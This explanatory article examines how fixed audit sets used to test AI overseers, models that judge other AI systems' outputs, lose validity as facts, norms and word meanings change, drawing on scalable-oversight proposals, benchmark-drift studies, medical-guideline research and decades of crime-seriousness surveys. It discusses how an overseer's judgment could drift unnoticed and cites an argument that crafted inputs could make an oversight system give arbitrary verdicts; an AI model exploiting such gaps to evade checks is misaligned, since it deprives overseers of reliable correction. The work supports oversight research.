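# How fixed audit sets for AI overseers age, and how to renew them

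## What a fixed audit set is and what it is meant to show

An AI overseer is an AI model that judges or approves the outputs of other AI systems on people's behalf. One overseer might review code written by a programming agent and decide whether it can go into a product. Another might grade thousands of a chatbot's answers to guide the chatbot's further training. A fixed audit set is a collection of cases, each a scenario or question with any background material attached. Auditors give the overseer the same cases at intervals over the years to see whether its verdicts have changed.

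Keeping the cases unchanged probably makes the comparison fair over a few months. Over several years, however, an unchanged case can lose its validity because the world, the norms or the judges have changed. This loss of validity is called "aging", and it can make a sound overseer appear to have drifted, or hide real drift.

### Why AI systems judge other AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. People need these methods partly because a company that runs AI agents day and night cannot hire enough people to read everything the agents produce. The harder problem is that people judge some work badly even when they have the time, such as a very long proof or a security review of a large body of code.

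OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) is an early proposal of this type. It starts from the premise that developers need some way to evaluate how well a system does a task in order to train it on that task. In iterated amplification, a person shows how to split a task into simpler sub-tasks instead of labelling data or writing a reward function (a formula that scores the system's behaviour). Copies of the current model do the sub-tasks, the person combines the results, and developers train the next model to reach the combined answer directly. That model then helps with the next, harder round. OpenAI called the idea preliminary and had completed experiments only on simple toy problems.

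Debate is another scheme. In the version Sam Bowman describes in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a human judge answers a two-choice question (the toy example is whether turtles are bad) after AI systems argue over it. Bowman traces the idea to an earlier proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

In both amplification and debate, a person gives the verdict at first, but there is pressure to hand that role to models. The helpers in amplification do more of the judging with each round, and a debate runs faster and costs less with a model as judge than with a person.

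### How an overseer's judgment could shift unnoticed

An overseer's judgment can drift, most obviously through retraining. Developers replace an overseer with a newer version, which they may train partly on the older one's verdicts, so a small bias in one version can pass to the next. Judgment can also drift without retraining, through long deliberation. An overseer that works through thousands of sub-questions before answering may reach a conclusion its designers never intended, even if each step looked reasonable. The people in charge are badly placed to notice either kind of drift, because they brought in the overseer to check work they could not check themselves.

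Christiano, an alignment researcher and the main proponent of amplification, stated a version of this worry early on in a post on corrigibility, quoted in Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). He wrote that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences. If it inherited a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the distortion may persist, or may "drift further if subsequent agents also fail to pass on their values correctly".

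Christiano's proposed solution to this problem is a corrigible agent, roughly one that accepts correction and wants its overseer's real preferences to prevail. Such an agent would prefer successors that track those preferences more closely, so an initial error should shrink over the generations. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that this "basin of attraction" is an abstract description of engineers testing to find problems, understanding them, and designing fixes. If so, errors do not shrink unless someone's test catches them, and an audit set is one such test.

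Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He suggested some possible reasons himself, including that amplification might magnify kinds of error that are hard to control and that corrigibility might not survive the process. One commenter doubted that alignment would last through even the first step in extreme situations, because those are hard to test. The same doubt applies to audit sets, since steady verdicts on familiar cases are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

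Another comment in that thread, by the user eric_langlois, won $3,000 of the prize money. It addressed a defence in which designers split a question into pieces so small that no single helper sees enough to fall for a manipulative argument. Langlois replied that the whole system could still be open to attack. If the helpers together can carry out any computation, as surprisingly simple systems often can, then a crafted input could make the system produce arbitrary output even though every helper behaved properly. If that is right, inspecting the parts can't replace checking the final verdicts.

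Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, applied the same worry to people. Two of Dai's posts from December 2018, listed on the LessWrong tag page *Human-AI Safety*, argue that many AI safety problems probably have human counterparts. People's values may give senseless answers in situations very different from the ones that formed them, and even a well-meaning AI may push people into such situations or persuade them with wrong arguments. The wiki page *Human safety problem* records a blunter version, in which humans are "safe" only in the sense that they have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

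Old verdicts are worth storing because the people who check an overseer may shift along with it, perhaps under its influence. Their agreement with it would then prove little. A verdict recorded in 2024 has not shifted with them, so it provides a fixed point of comparison.

None of these texts reports a deployed overseer whose judgment drifted, or estimates how fast drift might happen. Their arguments still seem a good enough reason to check, since a check of this kind requires few resources.

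### The audit, step by step

Auditors first fix the wording of the cases, the attachments and the instructions to the overseer, and record the date. Next they take a snapshot, which is a stored, unchanged version of the overseer from a known date, run every case through it and save its verdicts. Years later they give the same cases, unchanged, to the overseer then in use and count how many verdicts differ.

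The filed verdicts are only a baseline, because they record what the snapshot decided, which may be wrong. A verdict is a reference answer when people have reviewed the case and recorded the verdict as correct as of a stated date. Careful auditors keep the two kinds of record separate.

In an invented example, an audit set holds 200 cases in which an AI agent asks permission to do something. The 2024 snapshot approves 80 of them, and the 2027 overseer approves 108. Has the overseer drifted?

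The approval rate has risen from 40% to 54%, a net gain of 28 approvals. Auditors can't tell from these totals how many verdicts changed. If the later overseer kept all 80 of the old approvals and added 28, then 28 verdicts changed. If it reversed all 80 and approved 108 of the 120 cases the snapshot had refused, then 188 changed. Those would be very different overseers, so auditors need the case-by-case record as well as the totals.

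Some of the changes may mean nothing, since a model can give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole net shift of 28. The assumption most favourable to chance is that 188 verdicts flipped, each independently and with equal odds of going either way. Even then, a net shift of 28 or more in either direction would occur only about one time in twenty, and with fewer flips it would be rarer. The shift probably has a systematic cause, but it is difficult to say what.

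### The hidden premise

The usual inference is short. The cases are the same, the verdicts differ, and therefore the judge has changed.

If a model receives identical text, has no access to anything else, and gives systematically different answers in 2027 than it did in 2024, it is hard to dispute that the model has changed. But auditors want to know whether the overseer has become laxer or has begun to apply a different standard from the one people gave it. To conclude that from the count, they must also assume, usually without saying so, that the meaning of each case and the right verdict on it stayed the same between those years.

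Take the premise away and the 28 extra approvals could be 28 new mistakes. They could also be 28 corrections, or some of each.

The premise matters just as much when the count is zero. Suppose the 2027 overseer had approved exactly the same 80 cases. If the snapshot had been right about every case in 2024, and the right verdict on 28 of them had since changed, the 2027 overseer would be wrong about all 28. Comparing its verdicts with the stored ones would still show no differences, which most auditors would take as good news.

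The premise can fail in four ways. New facts can change the right answer, as when an agent in a case recommends a medicine that doctors thought safe in 2024 but a later trial finds harmful. Norms can also change, and such changes are hard to score. A remark under the heading *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* gives the reason, which is that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. A case's setting can become dated, so that a later judge may not understand an old office routine or device and may answer a different question from the one the writers intended. Finally, an overseer that has already seen the cases or their stored verdicts (exposure) may repeat those answers instead of judging afresh.

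These failures can occur together, even within one case, and they don't all move the count in the same direction. Exposure to the stored verdicts tends to hide differences, while new facts tend to create them. The totals of 80 and 108 alone are consistent with any mixture of these failures, but a two-by-two test, in which the old and new judges each review the old and new versions of the cases, can go a long way toward separating them.

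### Where the evidence comes from

No published audit of this kind appears to have run over several years, with frozen cases, a snapshot's stored verdicts and a series of later AI overseers. Evidence about how fixed cases age therefore has to come from older instruments, each of which only partly resembles an AI audit.

Moral-judgment tests are the closest in subject matter to a fixed audit set. They ask people to weigh dilemmas, and researchers have given the same dilemmas to new groups over long periods, in one case for 25 years without revision. Each round tests different people, and researchers can't retest the students of an earlier decade as they were then, whereas auditors who kept a snapshot of the overseer can run it again. But an overseer is a single model, so its oddities may recur across many verdicts instead of averaging out as they do in a large group of people.

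School assessments have the best-developed methods for replacing old questions while keeping results comparable with earlier years. Testing agencies repeat some questions from one round to the next and use them to link the results. This works well because thousands of pupils sit each test, so statisticians can estimate how hard every question is. An AI audit may have just two judges, one old and one new. Most school questions also have an answer that stays correct, whereas the right answer to a case about what an AI agent should be permitted to do may change.

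AI benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, test AI models, as the audit does. Models can absorb a test from their training data in a way that pupils cannot, so findings about exposure from benchmarks apply more directly to the audit than findings from the other two sources. But a benchmark generally measures ability, so a higher score is supposed to be better. With approval counts, nobody can tell whether 108 is better or worse than 80 without looking at the cases.

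## When new facts make a changed verdict correct

SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people. Its reference answer, China, was once correct, but the correct answer is now India. The question's wording and meaning have not changed. A model that changed its verdict from China to India when the facts changed was right both times, but the check would mark its new answer wrong and pass a model that still says China.

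The same can happen to any audit case whose verdict rests on a fact about the world. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025; final version March 2026) opens with the population question, then measures how common the problem is in five question sets that developers still use to test models' factual knowledge.

### Counting expired answers

The researchers first separated out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, label every question three times and kept the majority label. They then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They searched Wikipedia first and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer, but this worked for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, a second routine split the question into smaller ones and searched Google until Qwen2.5-14B judged the evidence sufficient or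 15 attempts had passed. Eight models then answered the questions, and a judge model decided which answers stated the same fact.

Each question now has three answers: the stored one (y), the current one (y\*) and the model's own (ŷ). With N time-sensitive questions, and square brackets that equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, the three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) × Σ [y ≠ y\*]
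- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) × Σ [ŷ = y\* and ŷ ≠ y]
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) × Σ ([ŷ = y\*] − [ŷ = y])

The population question adds one to the drift count whatever the model's answer is. If the answer is India, the question also adds one to the misleading count, because a correct answer is marked wrong, and it raises the gap by one. If the answer is China, the misleading count doesn't change and the gap falls by one. A positive gap therefore means that the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the stored answers.

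| Question set | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 37.05% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 63.78% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 24.19% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 36.88% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 28.26% |

The drift scores are shares of the time-sensitive questions only, which make up about 1,935 of the 25,705 questions, or 7.5%. It would therefore be seriously wrong to say that 64% of BoolQ is out of date.

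The misleading rate ranged from 7.56% to 24.06%. It was highest for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where the model gave the current answer but was marked wrong on almost a quarter of the time-sensitive questions. The gap was positive for 70% of the pairs of model and question set.

### How far to trust the drift scores

Three people checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.52% of them correct, with only moderate agreement. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the stored one and count as drift, so these errors inflate the scores. But the search routine could also understate drift, because its instructions allowed evidence that was not the most recent and told the model to object to outdated evidence only if it was more than a decade old. The labelling step tends to overcount time-sensitive questions. In a check of 150 questions it missed none, but the reported accuracy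 figures imply that about one in six of those it flagged were not time-sensitive.

BoolQ's score is also odd because TriviaQA is two years older, yet its score is far lower. And since BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, a drift of 64% would mean that its stored answers are now correct less often than random guesses.

The highest and lowest published drift figures, for BoolQ and Natural Questions, look like a copying error. Both are identical, to two decimals, to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same two sets, and both conflict with the published results for GPT-4o-mini. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.11% where the stored answer contradicted the current one. In the remaining 60.67%, its answer matched both, so at most about 39% of BoolQ's stored answers can have expired. The same reasoning gives a drift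 of at least 35% for Natural Questions, well above the published 24.19%. If the published figures are a copying error, BoolQ has hardly drifted more than TriviaQA, and the drift in all five sets is probably between 28% and 40%, though the upper end for Natural Questions is a guess.

The choice of models is a further limit. Seven of the eight are open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the eighth is GPT-4o-mini, and all date from 2023 or 2024. This matters little for the drift score, which compares stored answers with the web, but the misleading rates may differ for the much stronger overseers now in use. In the Qwen family, larger models agreed more often with the current facts. If that pattern holds, stronger overseers would lose more marks for correct answers.

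Anonymous reviewers of Jiang and colleagues' paper raised several of these points, objecting that language models did most of the labelling with limited human checks, that the work covers only factual questions, and that it offers no remedy. One reviewer multiplied the two percentages for each set and found that expired questions make up between 0.82% (TriviaQA) and 8.77% (BoolQ) of the whole set. Jiang and colleagues replied that the damage falls on the time-sensitive questions, so it should be measured there.

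The reviewer's number is more useful to an auditor. The corrected range for BoolQ implies that about 4% to 5% of the whole set has expired in six years. The same share of the invented 200-case audit, where approvals rose from 80 to 108, would be 8 to 11 cases. New facts could then explain some of the 28 extra approvals but not most of them, unless the auditors had drawn their cases from a field where facts change faster than in trivia.

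### Old documents attached to a case

Each BoolQ question comes with a short passage. Jiang and colleagues ran the time-sensitive questions with and without it. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 2.67%, meaning its answers matched the current answer on 12 more of the 450 questions than they matched the stored one. With the passage, the gap fell to -12.22%, or 55 more matches with the stored answer. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 4.44% to -14.89%. All eight models had negative gaps with the passage, although Llama-2-7B's was already negative without it and hardly changed.

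The likely reason is that the passage dates from the time of the stored answer and supports it, and a model given a text tends to answer from it, even where it would have given a newer answer from memory. This is hardly a fault, since BoolQ is a reading test. Not every example of a stale passage is convincing, either. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers cite a question about whether viewers have to pay for ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The stored answer is yes, but the passage describes only a paid version without adverts, so the answer may have been wrong from the start.

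Audit cases often include background material such as a policy memo, a product manual or a log. If auditors freeze a 2024 memo together with the case, a 2027 overseer will be more likely to reach the 2024 verdict because it is given the 2024 facts. This helps auditors test whether the overseer still draws the same conclusion from the same information, but it hides whether the overseer would notice that the memo is out of date. Auditors therefore have to state in the instructions whether the overseer should take the attached material as true. Otherwise two overseers may disagree only because one of them trusted the memo.

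### How fast different facts perish

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions divided equally into four classes. Three classes are for questions whose answers are never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing. *HalluLens* (2025) defines slow-changing answers as those that typically change over several years, and fast-changing answers as those that change within a year or less. The fourth class is for questions with a false premise, such as a question about the text of a tweet that nobody sent. *FreshLLMs* warns that FreshQA's answers need regular updates.

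These classes fit audit cases fairly well if auditors apply them to the facts the verdict depends on. A case may mention this year's price of a medicine, which will soon be wrong, while the verdict depends on whether the dose is lethal. Over a three-year audit, most fast-changing facts will expire at least once, and some slow-changing ones probably will too. A false premise can also become true if the event it describes happens after the case is written.

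In medicine, verdicts change slowly, and a mistake could hurt someone. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are sometimes redone. The verdict had changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions with more than one review. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review found too little evidence to say, and the 2019 review found that they may help, though perhaps only a little.

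A third is a high rate, probably because reviewers return to the questions where they expect news. Another 12,122 reviews had no update, and if those count as unchanged, the rate drops to about 4%. Most of the changes were not full reversals. The paper's label counts imply that 115 of the 512 changed verdicts, about 22%, switched between "supported" and "refuted". Another 237 went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, and 160 went the other way.

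Vladika and colleagues then put the 512 questions to eight models, which chose among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. A model guessing at random among the three options would do so a third of the time, so these rates are weak evidence for the paper's explanation that the models relied on old knowledge. Better evidence comes from the open corpus used to train the model OLMo 2, where the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones, since people have had longer to cite them. A newly trained overseer may therefore still give the old verdict on a treatment because more pages repeat it.

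Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 revised recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Only 148 removed a recommendation or replaced it with another. The others added advice or altered a dose, a threshold, the group of eligible patients or the strength of the recommendation. These smaller changes can still flip an audit verdict. For example, if a new guideline limits a drug to patients up to 65, it becomes wrong to approve an agent's proposal to give the drug to a 70-year-old, though approval was correct under the old guideline.

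### An overseer that is behind the times

The overseer can be out of date instead of the stored answer. Suppose an agent cites a treatment guideline from 2026 and the overseer's training data end in 2025. The guideline isn't in its training data, so the overseer treats it as made up and refuses. In the audit totals, this error looks like strictness. The problem is worst when auditors run a stored snapshot of the overseer on cases written after its knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing).

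A stated cutoff date is also only a rough guide to what an overseer knows. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. An overseer may therefore miss facts from a few years before its cutoff.

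Telling the overseer the new fact may not solve the problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 13 AI judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then swapped the reference for a different name. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann (a plausible swap) or with a man unconnected to football (a random one). The task was as easy as before, since the judge still only had to check whether the candidate and the reference gave the same name.

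On FreshQA questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% under random swaps, and from 98.0% to 89.6% under plausible ones. The loss was especially severe where judges had to accept a candidate that matched the swapped reference. It almost vanished when the swapped reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges were putting their own knowledge above the reference and are unlikely to have misunderstood the instructions.

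Every swapped reference in this experiment was false, and we would often want a judge to reject an absurd one. A true new fact resembles the plausible swaps, on which GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points, depending on the question set, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it graded answers, and warns that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 may be worse. That warning extrapolates from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, so GPT-5's results as a judge seem to be better evidence. The problem has probably shrunk for current overseers that are given the new fact, but in ordinary use an overseer often has no reference at all.

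The judges resisted most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly, probably because they hold weaker beliefs about the quickly changing ones. This helps with facts that auditors update every few months, but less with a fact that changed after decades, such as which country is the most populous, because a judge may treat it as permanent.

These results seem to conflict with BoolQ, where the models deferred to the text they were given. The difference may be that a BoolQ passage is a coherent paragraph about the topic, while a swapped reference is just a name with no supporting text. If that is right, auditors who have to tell an overseer about a new fact should include the source and a sentence of explanation.

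### Four remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add an as-of date to the instructions, telling the overseer to judge the case as things stood on, say, 1 March 2024. The stored answer then stays valid permanently. But the overseer has to set aside whatever it has learned since, and the instruction doesn't remove that knowledge from the model. In the earlier example of a medicine that a later trial finds harmful, an overseer that knows of the trial may give more weight to a minor side effect in the 2024 file than any judge would have given it in 2024. This can happen even if the overseer never mentions the trial or relies on it in any way that an auditor could spot.

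Researchers have tried firmer wording. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses prompts that tell a model its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and forbid reasoning from later events. One of its tests has 689 questions that name no dates or events, so later knowledge can affect the answer only indirectly, as in the medicine case. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) starts from a similar prompt and adds recall-based prompting to strengthen it.

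On the guideline questions, GPT-5 chose the right option for the current guideline in 79.7% of cases. When Guan and colleagues asked what the earlier guideline had recommended, naming its year, it was right in only 37.73%, and search tools raised that to 51.87% at best. In another test, they took guidelines that had changed once and asked about the old and the new advice for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the change in the correct year in 3.64% of the items. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model never learned the old guideline, not because it couldn't ignore the new one. In either case, giving it an as-of date does not reliably make it apply the old guideline.

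A dated fact sheet is less demanding for the overseer. The auditors attach a short list of the facts that matter, with the date on which they held, and tell the overseer to rely on it. The BoolQ passages show how strongly attached text can steer a model, which is useful here. Fact sheets also help auditors tell whether the case or the judge has changed. But somebody has to keep the sheets correct. Jiang and colleagues report that refreshing the 798 answers for Natural Questions cost $49.53, about six cents each. At that price, refreshing an audit set of 200 cases would cost about $12, but at the error rate in their human check, about 21 of the new answers would be wrong, and the main expense would be paying an expert to find them.

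Even a correct fact sheet does not guarantee a correct verdict. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, and carried over every part of the change in 77.9%. Telling a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to put the new evidence first reduced how much outdated advice it repeated, but barely changed its rate of complete updates (58.5% before, 59.3% after). GPT-5 graded the answers, though two clinicians who checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers found an even wider gap between recognising a change and applying all of it. A fact sheet that omits the old recommendation might work better, because the overseer couldn't mix it with the new one.

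Versioned reference answers change only the scoring, not the case or the overseer. The auditors keep both China and India as answers, each with the dates between which it was correct, and score every verdict against the answer that was valid when the overseer gave it. A snapshot that answered China while that was true and a later overseer that answers India both get full marks. Of the four remedies, this is the only one that works even if the overseer doesn't follow its instructions, which is a strong reason to use it for every case that depends on a perishable fact. This requires regular review, perhaps yearly for slow-changing facts and every few months for fast-changing ones. Dates can also be hard to set. Two medical societies may revise their advice two years apart, and the reference answer for that period should list both verdicts as defensible. If an overseer doesn't have the new fact,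 versioned answers only let the auditors mark its verdict wrong.

Auditors can also avoid facts that are likely to change from the start. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) is about automatically sorting questions by whether their answers change, and such a sorter could screen draft cases with little effort. It would remove only about 7.5% of the material in the five question sets. An overseer's work probably depends on changing facts more than trivia does, since it involves software versions, known security holes, prices and current regulations. A set without any of these would stay valid for longer but test less of the job.

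Invented facts partly avoid this problem. A case can describe a fictional medicine and state its effects in full, so that no later trial can overturn them and the overseer's knowledge cutoff doesn't matter. But the overseer may notice that the medicine doesn't exist and treat the case as an exercise. Even a correct verdict can't show whether the overseer would have caught a real medicine that doctors have since stopped using.

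## When moral and social norms change

New discoveries can't change a case's invented facts, but its verdict also depends on a norm, such as how much an agent may do without asking permission. People can change their minds about that norm while the facts stay the same. The longest record of such changes comes from a list of 19 criminal offences that one psychologist first gave to students in 1927 and another gave to students in 1998.

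### Nineteen offences in 171 pairs

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to compare the seriousness of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, burglary, kidnapping and homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs, guessing if the two seemed equal. Some students in an earlier trial hadn't known all the terms, so he gave everyone a sheet of short definitions.

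Thurstone assumed that an offence doesn't look equally serious every time someone judges it. Its apparent seriousness varies around an average, called its scale value, in the shape of a normal curve. The further apart two scale values are, the larger the share of students who pick the worse offence. In the simplest version of the model, all offences vary by the same amount, and

z_ij = S_i − S_j

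Here S_i and S_j are the scale values of offences i and j, and z_ij is the normal deviate of the share of students who judged i worse than j. A normal deviate is the point on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the area below it. If the students split evenly, z is 0 and the offences are equally serious. If 90% call A worse than B, z is 1.28. If 55% call B worse than C, z is only 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C.

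To place an offence on the scale, Thurstone averaged its deviates over all its comparisons. He then set vagrancy, the mildest offence, at zero, which put seduction at 2.27 and forgery at 1.56. From these values, the simplest model predicts that 76% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery. The prediction rose to 83% when Thurstone let judgments of each offence vary by a different amount, and 82% of the students actually called seduction worse.

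Thurstone acknowledged as a weakness that his model describes one person judging the same pair many times, whereas he had 266 people judge each pair once. An AI overseer fits the model better in this respect, since auditors can run it on the same pair hundreds of times. But if it always picks the same side, that side's share of the judgments is 100%, the other's is 0%, and the normal deviate is infinite. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, reports the usual advice to treat shares of 98% and above, or 2% and below, as missing. Auditors could therefore use a very consistent overseer's judgments to rank the items, but not to measure the distances between them.

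### What moved between 1927 and 1998

In 1927 the students judged all four sex offences on the list (evidently rape, seduction, adultery and abortion) to be more serious than any property offence. Later researchers repeated the comparison several times:

| Year | Judges | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 266 Chicago students | 19 |
| 1966 | comparable American students | the same 19 |
| 1974 | a comparable group | the same 19 and seven from Watergate |
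| 1988 (published) | 80 West German students | 10 |
| 1998 | 260 American college students | the same 19 |

*Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later* (Coombs, 1967) repeated the comparison in 1966 and found that the sex offences other than rape had fallen relative to offences against people and property. They had fallen further by the 1974 round, which also added seven offences from the Watergate scandal. Only crimes involving a direct personal threat ranked above the Watergate offences. The students compared old and new offences in one exercise, so the old offences could be used to place the new ones on the scale, which is a simple form of linking. According to Trynes, a further repetition in 1977 found that the trend had continued.

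Rape ranked first in 1927 and second in 1966, and it stayed second in the later rounds that Trynes reviews. This was hardly a change, because 56% of the 1927 students who compared rape directly with homicide had already called homicide worse. Rape came first that year only because of its comparisons with the other 17 offences.

Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, obtained scales quite similar to the earlier ones. But Trynes reports that in Borg's results property crimes had risen on the scale and crimes against people had fallen. The comparison covers ten offences and Borg's data came from a different country, so it is hard to tell whether time or place made the difference.

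The 1998 round copied the original most closely, using the same pairs and definitions and almost the same number of students. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, found a correlation of 0.51 between the 1927 and 1998 scale values and interpreted it as surprising stability. Only bootlegging fell outside the 95% lines on his chart, while seduction and vagrancy fell just outside the narrower 68% lines. Bootlegging and seduction had ranked higher in 1927.

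Stone overstates how stable the values were. With a correlation of 0.51, the 1927 values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the 1998 values (0.51² = 0.26). More than 250 students judged every pair, so chance would have moved the scale values little, and the correlation would have been close to 1 if nothing had changed. The control lines also give his reading little support. Stone does not say whether he drew them from the scatter of the points. If he did, they grow wider as more offences move, and few offences can ever fall outside them.

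Some of the movement may come from changes in what the words mean. In 1927, during Prohibition, bootlegging meant supplying illegal alcohol, but a student in 1998 might have thought of pirated concert recordings. Seduction was a crime in many American states, typically committed by a man who persuaded a woman to have sex by falsely promising marriage, but the word now mostly suggests charm. The definitions should have limited this confusion if the students read them. Even so, a student who knew what a bootlegger did in 1927 might have thought it trivial because Prohibition had ended.

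A related worry is that students in different decades picture milder or nastier examples of the same crime. Trynes tested ten crimes, first by name alone and then in short descriptions with more or less harm to the victim. As expected, the amount of harm changed a crime's position on the scale. But people agreed with each other about as much as they had on the names alone, and Trynes concluded that they do not picture a specific scenario when they judge a name. If so, this worry is probably smaller than the one about words such as "seduction".

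### A scale without a fixed zero

Paired comparisons measure only the differences between scale values. Adding the same amount c to every value leaves those differences unchanged, because (S_i + c) − (S_j + c) = S_i − S_j. If the students of 1998 had found all 19 offences less serious by the same amount, they would have underlined the same words.

The convention of setting vagrancy at zero can mislead. If people stopped minding vagrancy and changed their minds about nothing else, the other 18 offences would all appear to have become more serious. For the same reason, the paired comparisons can't show whether the students of 1966 minded adultery less than those of 1927 did, or minded theft more.

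An overseer could become laxer on all requests in this way. In the invented audit from the first section, it might approve 108 requests instead of 80 and still rank all 200 in the same order of acceptability as the snapshot did. Auditors who used only pairs would find no change. They also need approve-or-refuse verdicts, which show a general shift but miss any change that doesn't flip a verdict.

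Ratings on a numbered scale can, in principle, show a general rise. In 1972 the sociologist Peter Rossi and colleagues had people rate 140 offences on a nine-point scale, and Cullen, Link and Polanzi (1982) repeated the survey in *Seriousness of Crime Revisited*. Ratings for white-collar crime had risen more than those for any other category, especially for corporate price-fixing and white-collar offences that physically harm people, but respondents still judged white-collar crime less serious than most other crime. An auditor who checked only whether white-collar crime had overtaken other categories would have missed most of the rise.

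Ratings have problems too. Rossi's respondents often gave the worst crimes a 9, the highest rating, so those ratings could not rise. People may also start to use the numbers differently, so that a 6 in one survey means what a 5 meant in the other. Researchers can't distinguish this from a change in norms using the ratings alone.

### Hate speech and old benchmarks

For AI models, the closest evidence comes from hate speech, where both the words and people's sense of what is offensive keep changing. In Britain, for example, "gammon" went from meaning ham to being a political insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models to see whether those that do well on fixed hate-speech benchmarks also cope with such changes. GPT-4o was probably the strongest model tested, so the results describe systems well behind current overseers.

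Their first experiment used 3,000 labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The models had to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic", and the researchers computed an F1 score for each year. For hateful posts, F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. On non-hateful posts it barely changed, from 0.737 to 0.742. Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models miss newer insults because they rely on older meanings, for which they have seen more examples.

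A change in the mix of posts explains most of this pattern. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post and apparently labeled every post respectful. For such a model, F1 on non-hateful posts equals 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are non-hateful. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so p rose from about 50% to about 71%. The smaller share of hateful posts alone lowers F1 on those posts, because a model with the same false-alarm rate now raises more false alarms for each hateful post it catches.

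If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 rates of correct flags and false alarms, its score on hateful posts would still have dropped to about 0.64 by 2022 because the mix of posts changed. Its actual score fell to 0.60, so the changed mix accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop. New meanings may explain the rest, but the experiment is much weaker evidence for them than it appears from the raw scores. Each post also has only one label, so the experiment can't show whether people would now judge a 2017 post differently.

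The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, where the second sentence replaced an ordinary expression with a recently coined word or sense, such as "doomscrolling". A model should give both sentences the same label, yet six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Google's Perspective API, a tool built to score toxicity, did so on only 2.9% and was also the most accurate. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with new words, so it would help to know how often the models change their label when one ordinary word replaces another.

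Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these two experiments with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. The eight rank correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and all eight 90% intervals included zero. The fixed benchmarks agreed somewhat better with each other, at 0.36 on average, but with 20 models the interval for a single correlation of that size would also just reach zero. The title's claim that static benchmarks leave something out is reasonable. Supporting the stronger claim, that the models that do best on them are not the most robust to change, would take more than 20 models. For an auditor, a model's good score on an old hate-speech test is therefore only weak evidence that it will do well, or badly, on new posts.

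### Should the old verdicts remain the standard?

Suppose that in 2027 an overseer approves something it refused in 2024, and most people have changed their minds in the same direction. Auditors have to decide whether to count the approval as an error.

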